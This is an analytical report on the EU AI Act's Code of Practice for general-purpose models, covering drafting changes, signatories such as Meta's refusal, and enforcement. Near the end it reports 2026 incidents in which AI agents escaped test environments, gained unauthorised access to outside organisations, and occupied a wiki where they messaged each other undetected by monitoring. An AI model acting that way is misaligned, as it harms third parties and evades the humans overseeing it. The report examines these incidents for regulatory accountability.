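The final text requires outsiders to test the model, whereas the third draft asked them for a broader assessment of its systemic risks that included tests. But companies that advertise for evaluators have to search for longer, because the suggested period for a public call rose from two weeks to 20 business days. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that contributed to all four working groups, welcomed the requirement but wanted more detail on how it would work.

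Some of the exemptions can reasonably be traced to company demands. The requirement itself remained despite those demands and the lack of explicit support for it in the statute.

### Key performance indicators

A key performance indicator is a measurable sign of whether a company has done what it promised. The chairs planned from the start to attach indicators to the Code's measures, and the second draft contained preliminary examples. By the third draft they had removed them all and told participants not to expect any in the final version.

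The chairs' main reason was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. One approach counted the engineering hours a company spent on drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A company could assign ten engineers for a month, record the hours and still miss a dangerous ability that a better team would have found in a day. The chairs also thought the approach did not suit the size and structure of many companies.

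This is a good objection to counting hours, but not to every indicator. The chairs could, for example, have asked companies to report how often outside testers got past a model's safeguards. They did turn some indicators into ordinary measures, including the rule that a company must describe its copyright policy in a single document.

Removing the key performance indicators left the AI Office with fewer numbers to check. The statute does not explain the removal, because Article 56 provides for such indicators "as appropriate". Company pressure may have contributed, since some participants had read the indicators as compulsory and complained that the rules on allocating responsibility were too prescriptive. But the chairs repeatedly gave a specific technical reason in their notes, and it is at least as convincing.

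### The list of systemic risks

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, automated research was part of loss of control, and discrimination had moved to a list of other risks that companies might need to consider.

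Google and Microsoft had asked for the change to how the Code treats discrimination, arguing in identical words in their papers on the second draft that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions. The request did have a common source, but it might have been a trade association whose wording both companies copied.

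In the notes that the European Commission published with the third draft, the chairs explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They considered some of the risks they had removed serious, but thought that other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, disputed this. It pointed out that recital 110 of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It argued that the chairs had read the definition of systemic risk too narrowly by requiring high-impact capabilities to cause the risk.

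The Act's definition supports the chairs' position, since weaker models can also discriminate, but the recital supports the other side because it names discrimination. The chairs could therefore have kept discrimination on the mandatory list without contradicting the Act.

The AI Office inserted a box in the second draft that stressed the legal definition of systemic risk and suggested that guidelines might be a better place for the subject. Google and Microsoft wrote their papers in response to that draft, so the papers cannot have caused the Office's doubts. However, providers had been meeting the chairs since October and may have raised the point earlier. The companies got what they asked for, but the chairs had a defensible legal reason of their own, and it is impossible to tell whether that reason or the companies' requests mattered more.

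The final version partly addressed the critics' objections. Under the third draft, companies had to select risks outside the mandatory list only if it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose them. The final Code more firmly requires companies to look for such risks, including risks to fundamental rights, though discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. Partnership on AI welcomed the wider coverage, and Benifei said that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Benifei also signed the letter complaining that late changes had weakened risk assessment.

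### Copyright

The Code's rules weakened most clearly for training data that a company gets from someone else. Suppose an AI company buys articles that another firm has copied from the web. The first draft would have required the company to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing the contract, and encouraged it to ask how the seller had respected authors' opt-outs.

Google and Microsoft argued that this kind of check in the second draft, and a separate measure on lawful access to copyrighted works, would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". The third draft only required the company to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the seller's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. It could do this by looking at the seller's website, and did not have to check individual works. The final Code dropped this requirement, leaving five copyright measures, as the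 European Parliament's research service notes in EPRS (2025).

Of the four changes, this one has the strongest link to company demands. The companies objected to that specific duty, and the chairs first reduced it and then removed it. Article 53 does not explain the change well, because it requires a policy for complying with copyright law in general and is not limited to a company's own crawlers. In the third draft, the chairs gave only one reason, that they wanted a simpler and clearer text. They have not publicly explained the final deletion, so even this link is an inference.

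Companies wanted the measure on lawful access changed, and so did at least one group with quite different aims. Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, reported that the measure was one of the more contested in the second draft and considered the scope of some copyright measures "unduly broad". The third draft replaced the general effort to ensure lawful access with specific rules against bypassing paywalls and crawling piracy sites.

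Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the weakening in one case. It reports that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, but the third draft contained both. Signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, except for open-source models. The final Code added a weaker rule for those models, requiring a warning in their documentation.

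Rightsholders also made some gains in the chapter that industry fought hardest over. The first draft only encouraged companies to appoint a contact point for complaints, while the third required one. The final text also requires signatories to act on complaints within a reasonable time. CCIA Europe objected that the final version had made the provisions on complaints and opt-outs worse for companies.

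## Which companies signed, which refused, and why?

Most of the leading American AI developers signed the Code, although some had criticized its drafts. As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, plus xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and no Chinese company is on the list.

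Eight of the 21 full signatories are American: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, ServiceNow and WRITER. Mistral AI, Pleias and LINAGORA are French, Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha are German, and Fastweb, Domyn and Almawave are Italian. The other five are Cohere, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

### How the list changed

The Commission named more companies in 2025 than it does now. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list on 1 August 2025. The Commission has since added three companies and removed eight:

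| Version of the list | Full signatories | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| By April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added |
| By 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta added, eight companies removed |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | No change |

The eight that left are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None of them is a well-known developer of general-purpose models, so their departure barely affects how much of the market the Code covers.

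The European Commission does not explain the removals on its page. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they had no model the Code could cover. They may also still be signatories, because the Commission names only those that agree to be listed. The names were gone by the day before enforcement began, so a clean-up of the list is plausible but unconfirmed.

Signatories are listed only with their consent, so a company could sign without appearing on the list. A large developer would have little reason to keep its signature secret, since much of the benefit comes from other people knowing about it.

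### What the main signatories said

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral does not seem to have published a detailed explanation, but its decision was not very surprising, since its head had already called the AI Act manageable.

On 11 July 2025, a day after the Code came out, OpenAI announced that it would sign. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the current version, which protected it against late changes to the text. OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing work it was already doing, such as its Preparedness Framework (a policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and its system cards (which describe a model's limits and test results).

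Much of OpenAI's announcement was about business. The company launched a European campaign for data centres, school programmes and partnerships with governments. It also complained that regulation had received too much attention in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups.

Anthropic gave reasons for signing that were closer to the Code's content. It had long argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify and reduce risks, and it described the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It mainly asked for flexibility. Anthropic had revised that policy several times as it learned from using it, and said the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code names.

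Anthropic also wanted groups such as the Frontier Model Forum to set common safety practices. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code defines "best practice" by what providers accept as best, so such a group could influence what the Code requires without any change to its text.

Google was the most openly reluctant signatory. Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" in February 2025. By July the drafters had dropped the check on purchased datasets that Google opposed. Google acknowledged in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was closer to what it wanted, but it was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose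 trade secrets.

Despite the worry about approvals, signatories don't need the AI Office's permission to release a model. However, they must finish their own risk assessment first, which could delay the release.

Nanna-Louize Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, wrote that the company was signing to build further trust in its models. She added that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification". The news site TechInformed reported both remarks.

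Among the smaller European signatories, Aleph Alpha gave the fullest explanation for signing, in *A Signature and a Stance*. The company liked the lighter obligations for smaller companies and the AI Office's preference for dialogue in enforcement. It had helped to shape the Code at the Office's invitation, although in 2023 it had lobbied against rules for models.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

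The second objection has some merit. The Code requires outside testing, for example, and the Act does not. But Kaplan did not say which measures went too far, so it is hard to know whether he meant this one. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because although signing gives no presumption of conformity, a company that refuses has even less guidance about what the Commission will accept.

Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European companies, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", as TipRanks reported. The letter requested a delay, so it shows that other companies shared Meta's dislike of the timetable, but it is weak evidence that they thought the Code exceeded the Act.

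Meta had made a broader case at an event it hosted in February 2025, where Kaplan called for the EU to change its "overbearing approach to tech regulation" so that Europe could benefit from open-source AI, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025). At the time Meta was known for publishing the parameters of its leading models, which lets anyone download and run them.

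### Meta since the refusal

Meta no longer releases its most capable models that way. It launched the first of its Muse models, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the parameters private. On 2 September it released version 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its parameters, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Meta has published the parameters of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer.

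In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta had not announced whether it would publish the model's parameters, and argued that this choice would determine the company's obligations under the Act. The choice probably matters much less for a model this advanced, because the exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. Meta would have to provide the full documentation either way.

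Meta's own figures suggest that even the first Muse Spark is in this group. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company reported more than 10 trillion tokens of training data for text, the same for images and video, and the same again for audio. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so with 30 trillion tokens a model would cross the 10^25 threshold at about 56 billion parameters:

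6 × (5.6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

The summary does not give the number of parameters, but 56 billion would be modest for a model meant to compete with the leaders. That figure is only an estimate, because Meta may not have trained on all the data exactly once, and some designs use only part of the model for each token.

Meta has not changed its position on the Code. The Act requires a training summary from every provider, and the form includes a question about whether the company has signed a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs. Meta answered "No" in the version dated July 2026. Its Muse Spark model reached the EU market on 8 April 2026, so it does not qualify for the extra time that the Act allows for models released before August 2025.

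The template's next question is which opt-out methods the company respects. Meta refers readers to a website about its crawlers and names no method. Elsewhere in the document, Meta writes that its crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols", which probably includes robots.txt. A photographer who had put an opt-out label inside an image file could not tell from this whether Meta would respect it. Meta gives the same web address when asked for the names of its crawlers and the main sites they visited.

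The summary covers only training data. Meta must also explain to the AI Office how it tests and secures its most capable models, but the Act does not require it to publish that explanation. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Meta's alternative to the Code's safety chapter is stronger or weaker.

Refusing to sign has not kept Meta out of the European market. It released Muse Image there in July 2026, according to Meta's training summary for the model. In December it introduced its Muse agent, which can help book trips and find products (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026).

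Meta signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, so it does not object to every voluntary code. The European Commission (2026) listed it among the 266 signatories in November. The general-purpose Code intrudes much further into a company's business because it covers how the company collects data, tests models and decides whether to release them, whereas labelling affects what a product does to its output.

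### xAI's partial signature

xAI is the only listed company to have used the option, reported in MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out*, of signing only part of the Code. In July 2025 it announced that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear "over-reach", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

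In its statement, xAI mixed criticism of the Act with criticism of the Code, so part of its complaint was about duties it would have whether or not it signed. It also gave no specific reason for rejecting the Transparency chapter, which mostly commits signatories to filling in a form and keeping it up to date.

According to Maynard, who compared providers' published training summaries, xAI states in its summary for Grok 4.5 that it has not signed the Code and respects opt-out signals directly. This need not contradict xAI's partial signature, because the question in the template concerns a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs, and xAI did not sign the copyright chapter.

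Although xAI signed the safety chapter, its public summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from training data, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The Act's template has a section on illegal content where a provider would normally describe such measures.

### Chinese developers and other absent companies

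TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies, and the latest one includes none either. DeepSeek and ByteDance stand out because both have published training summaries under the Act, so they evidently accept that at least some of its rules apply to them.

Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it did not sign. They may be reluctant to give a foreign regulator detailed information about their most advanced models, or they may expect little benefit from better relations with the Commission, but both explanations are guesses. Silence is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's open refusal, because a company can still sign at any time.

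Several Western companies with general-purpose models are also missing from the Code's list of signatories, including Midjourney, Adobe and the American start-up Thinking Machines. Midjourney, which makes image and video models, has published a training summary, and Maynard found summaries from the other two.

The summaries allow a limited comparison of signatories and non-signatories. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives each summary two grades. Among the non-signatories, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each received a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 received two grades of D+. Microsoft signed the whole Code, but its summary for Phi-4 received a D and an F. The grades do not measure compliance with the Code, because the summaries are a duty under the Act, but they suggest that a signature is a poor guide to how open a company is.

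### What different companies stand to gain

A company that sells access to a closed frontier model has the strongest reasons to sign. It has to meet the extra safety duties anyway and probably has a team working on them. Signing gives it a known set of measures to follow, and it can expect fewer questions from the Commission. Most of the information it hands over stays with the AI Office, so competitors don't see it.

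Signing can also help a company win customers. OpenAI was trying to sell its services to European governments, and a supplier that had rejected the EU's own code would have had to justify that decision to them. Mistral and OpenAI committed within about a day of the code's publication, and the other leading developers then risked looking less responsible if they did not sign.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to MLex. Companies did face pressure, since those that refuse may receive more requests for information. But "forcing" is too strong, because Meta refused and kept releasing models in Europe.

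Developers of open models have more to fear from the safety chapter, which they might see as a promise they can't keep. Alder, the invented signatory, decided to give only vetted users access to its model's hacking functions. If it published the model's parameters, anyone could run the model on their own computers and remove that restriction. Alder also couldn't recall the copies if it later found a new danger, and it might never learn of an incident involving one of them.

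Refusing to sign solves only part of this problem, because Article 55 applies to open models too. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models and still signed. Meta did not reconsider its refusal when it closed its leading models in 2026, which suggests that openness was at most part of its reason.

Signing places little burden on a small company with no covered model. The Commission accepts signatures from any "potential future provider", and the company can then tell customers that it is on the same official list as Google and OpenAI. It could also get useful contacts and early information from the signatories' taskforce.

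The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the Code's success. A small firm with no model adds as much to the total as OpenAI does, and Meta's absence matters more than the loss of all eight names that disappeared from the list.

### Did companies sign because they already did what the Code asks?

The companies that signed may have done so because the Code changed little for them, and their own statements support this explanation. Anthropic traced the Frameworks to its existing policy, OpenAI said the Code reinforced its existing measures, and Aleph Alpha wrote that the Code "affirms our direction".

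The Code resembles the leading companies' existing practices because its drafters borrowed from them. OpenAI wrote that its earlier safety work had helped to inform "a workable Code of Practice". The companies also had a reason to exaggerate the similarity, because a company that says it already meets a new standard looks responsible and avoids awkward questions about its past practices.

Some parts of the Code did require changes. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's instructions on compliance and audit structures "may conflict with existing processes and responsibility concepts". A company with an excellent testing programme could still have needed to reorganise who oversees risk, set up reporting to the AI Office and prepare to meet incident-reporting deadlines as short as two days.

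A year later, on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work corresponded to the Code. This would be expected whether OpenAI had complied all along or had spent the year catching up.

The companies that did not fully sign provide a better test. The explanation fits xAI reasonably well, which signed the chapter it said it agreed with and rejected the two it disliked. It fits Google poorly, which signed the Copyright chapter while publicly objecting to its approach to copyright. Google must have thought the benefits of signing, or the trouble of refusing, outweighed its objections.

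Meta fits this explanation least well. In February 2025 it published its own framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced models, so it started from a similar position to OpenAI and Anthropic. It could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, but chose not to. Existing practice probably made the safety chapter easier to accept, but companies with similar practices still reached different decisions. Meta's refusal is at least as consistent with its wider campaign against EU technology rules as with an objection to any particular measure in the Code.

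## Is the Code being followed and enforced?

Outsiders can check only a small part of what signatories do, because most of the evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence. Since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission is known only to have sent companies written questions. The clearest public sign of a signatory falling short is OpenAI's failure to report a May 2026 incident.

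### What outsiders can check

The Copyright chapter is the easiest to check from outside. For example, OpenAI has set up the complaints channel that the Code asks for. People can use its online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, to complain that the company has broken the chapter or to request model documentation, but the form doesn't show how quickly or how well OpenAI answers. Website owners can also search their server logs for crawlers that ignored robots.txt, as long as the crawlers identify themselves.

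Compliance with the Safety and Security chapter is much harder to check. A researcher can check a company's published safety framework for each element in Commitment 1, such as the risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. But the public version may omit tiers that are in the full framework, and it doesn't show whether the company restricted a model that reached a given tier.

Summaries of Model Reports would help, but companies have to publish them only where necessary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that they don't have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Comparing companies is also difficult, as GovAI found with biological risks.

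### What common benchmarks cover

Companies publish many benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how many of these questions relate to the risks in the Code.

The researchers used six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five were among those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google commonly report: MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test written by experts, to see whether it matched the Code better.

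They then sorted the questions using the Code's lists of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, while propensities are things it tends to do, such as discriminating or stating falsehoods as fact.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the sorting. To check it, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is:

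(0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

Gemini achieved that score for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both are good results for a task that involves so much judgment.

The researchers also decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four mandatory risks, because the Code doesn't link them explicitly:

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
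|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

The figure for manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from questions on bias and on hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. For MMLU, a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, so history questions can count as tests for manipulation. A question can also have several labels, so adding up the categories counts some questions more than once.

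The other three rows are more worrying. Most of the questions counted towards loss of control are about "misalignment with human intent", and these mainly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could get full marks on them and still evade its supervisors. No question in any of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can copy or improve itself, do AI research or collude with other AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam covers harmful uses and tool use better than the others, but only two of its 2,500 questions test offensive cyber skills.

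The study has two weaknesses that make the gap look larger or more certain than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The researchers list these tests among common benchmarks but did not include them in the six they analysed. A random sample of 597 questions would also probably contain none of the 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the experts could not check how well Gemini recognised the rarest categories.

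Even so, outsiders can learn very little from high scores on these benchmarks about whether a company follows the safety chapter. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not sufficient evidence of compliance. The Code's drafters evidently agreed, since they also required open-ended testing. Companies may run much better tests in private, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of them.

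### What stays confidential

The AI Office sees far more, including signatories' Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. None of these has to become public in full.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and might write less candid reports if competitors could read them.

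But the Commission also withholds information that seems harmless. In September 2026 it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson would not give the filing date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date would not help an attacker, but it would let the public judge whether OpenAI had reported the incident without undue delay, as the Act requires.

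### The Signatory Taskforce

Some of the interpretation of the Code's vaguer terms happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which signatories established on 30 January 2026. The AI Office chairs it. Membership is voluntary, and most signatories have joined (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The European Commission publishes the taskforce's member list and rules of procedure.

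The Taskforce has no formal power over companies, and it cannot amend the Code or decide whether a company complies with the Act. Its members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and may comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing. The Office can also use meetings to explain what it expects.

The Signatory Taskforce has been fairly active. The rules require only one meeting a year, but it held its fourth on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes two discussions in which the AI Office said how it interprets what companies should do.

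One was about "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. Alder, the invented signatory, has promised not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. If a rival released one, Alder might argue that criminals could now use the rival's model anyway, so its own would add little to the danger.

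The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is sensible, because otherwise the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. But the Office accepted that such clauses have a place, and it did not say what counts as exceptional, even though a rival's risky release may not be exceptional when developers are in a close race.

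The other discussion was about Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, which covers opt-outs. The AI Office expects signatories to tell rightsholders about their crawlers and how these follow robots.txt, and to disclose publicly what else they do to identify and respect opt-outs. The photographer in the earlier example could then find out whether a company respects a label inside an image file, and complain if it doesn't.

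The second reading favours rightsholders, so the Taskforce does not always make the regulator more lenient. Its membership is still one-sided, because authors, civil society groups and companies that refused to sign have no seat, although the Taskforce may ask outsiders for their views. The AI Office publishes only high-level summaries of meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. According to Werner, the Taskforce's role in preparing guidance does not replace formal public consultations, so outsiders can object before the Office adopts a reading as official guidance, but not when it simply tells members what it expects.

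### The Commission's powers and staff

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code, but they cooperated with the Office to different degrees. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as MLex reported. According to KFGO, a Commission spokesperson contrasted this with Anthropic, reporting "good exchanges" with the company but no agreement on access.

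Since 2 August the Commission has been able to compel them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, sets out the main powers by article of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
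| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information, without having to prove that the company's model is unsafe, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine companies that supply incomplete answers.

The AI Office has also opened three channels for tips. Gao reports that any person or company can use the general complaint tool, while downstream providers have their own channel for complaints about the models they build on. People who work with a model provider can report suspected breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool, which is useful because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

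It is doubtful whether the Office has enough people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan. The Commission questioned more than 30 companies in its first month of enforcement, so the unit had roughly one person per company. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most model tests, and a serious evaluation would occupy several specialists for at least that long. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work, according to Mätzler.

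*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong AI rules. Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

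### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

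More than 30 companies had to answer questions about how they comply with the copyright rules, including the duty to publish a summary of their training content. A smaller group, which develops the most advanced models, also had to answer questions about safety.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, gives the most detail on the safety questions. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

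These questions closely follow the Code, whose Safety and Security chapter specifically covers theft by an AI system and access for outside evaluators. The Act itself doesn't require outside testing, so if the Commission asked a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, about evaluators, it is already using the Code as a guide to what it expects from everyone. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received the safety questions, but none had replied when it published its report.

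Some developers of advanced models did not receive a letter. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with certain companies in recent months. Not writing to those companies is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means a company can't conclude much about its standing from whether it got a letter.

### The incidents of 2026

While the Commission was preparing to use its powers, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google reported a similar case in September, also involving three companies.

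OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all full signatories. The incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that every signatory must analyse. They do not prove that the companies broke the Code, which requires signatories to assess and reduce risks rather than prevent every accident.

According to Gao, Benifei publicly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is embarrassing for the Commission but doesn't show that OpenAI reported the breach late. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company could publish a blog post before its report is due.

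The evidence is stronger for an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for missing a deadline before its power to issue fines began on 2 August. It would probably have a better case if the report was still missing after that date.

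It is hard to tell which of the Code's deadlines applies to a third OpenAI incident. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki, wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Code sets deadlines for specific kinds of damage or security breach, so The Next Web argued that behaviour like this has no obvious deadline.

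OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident, which suggests that it thought it had to or preferred not to argue. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, responded that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Commission had published a template for these reports in November 2025.

Outside researchers revealed the agents' activity, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. The Code's deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report very little and still meet every deadline, though it might be breaking its separate commitment to monitor its models.

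The EU rules still go further than American ones on incident reporting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the events on the wiki. OpenAI promised to develop a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. In Europe, the company has a legal duty to report some of them, though the limits of that duty are uncertain.

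### Do the rules cover models in testing?

The Act may not cover several of the incidents, because it regulates companies that place models on the EU market and these incidents happened during tests. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it had never released. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

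The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That reading makes sense for a model that a company later sells, because it would be odd to require a developer to assess the risks of training only after training was over.

The Commission's reading works less well for a model that never goes on sale. Suppose Alder's model had broken into a hospital's network during a test in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Under that reading, Alder would have had to report the incident. But if Alder then cancelled the release, it could argue that the model had never been on the market, so the duty had never applied. A company's duty to report such an incident shouldn't depend on whether it later releases the model.

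The Commission could answer this argument in two ways. First, its guidance treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if the use affects the rights of people in the EU, as Alder's test arguably did. Second, according to Stan, the models involved in the Hugging Face case also included OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the whole incident fell outside the Act.

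Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is unsettled how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model. He attributed this to the Act's origins as product legislation. He also pointed to the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. For AI, he thought regulators might need to ask what the company had done to prevent the model from escaping.

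Even if the duties apply, some of the powers are poorly suited to this situation. For example, ordering a company to withdraw a model achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a company could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and moved to another. He thought the more important question was how regulators could stop such incidents from happening again.

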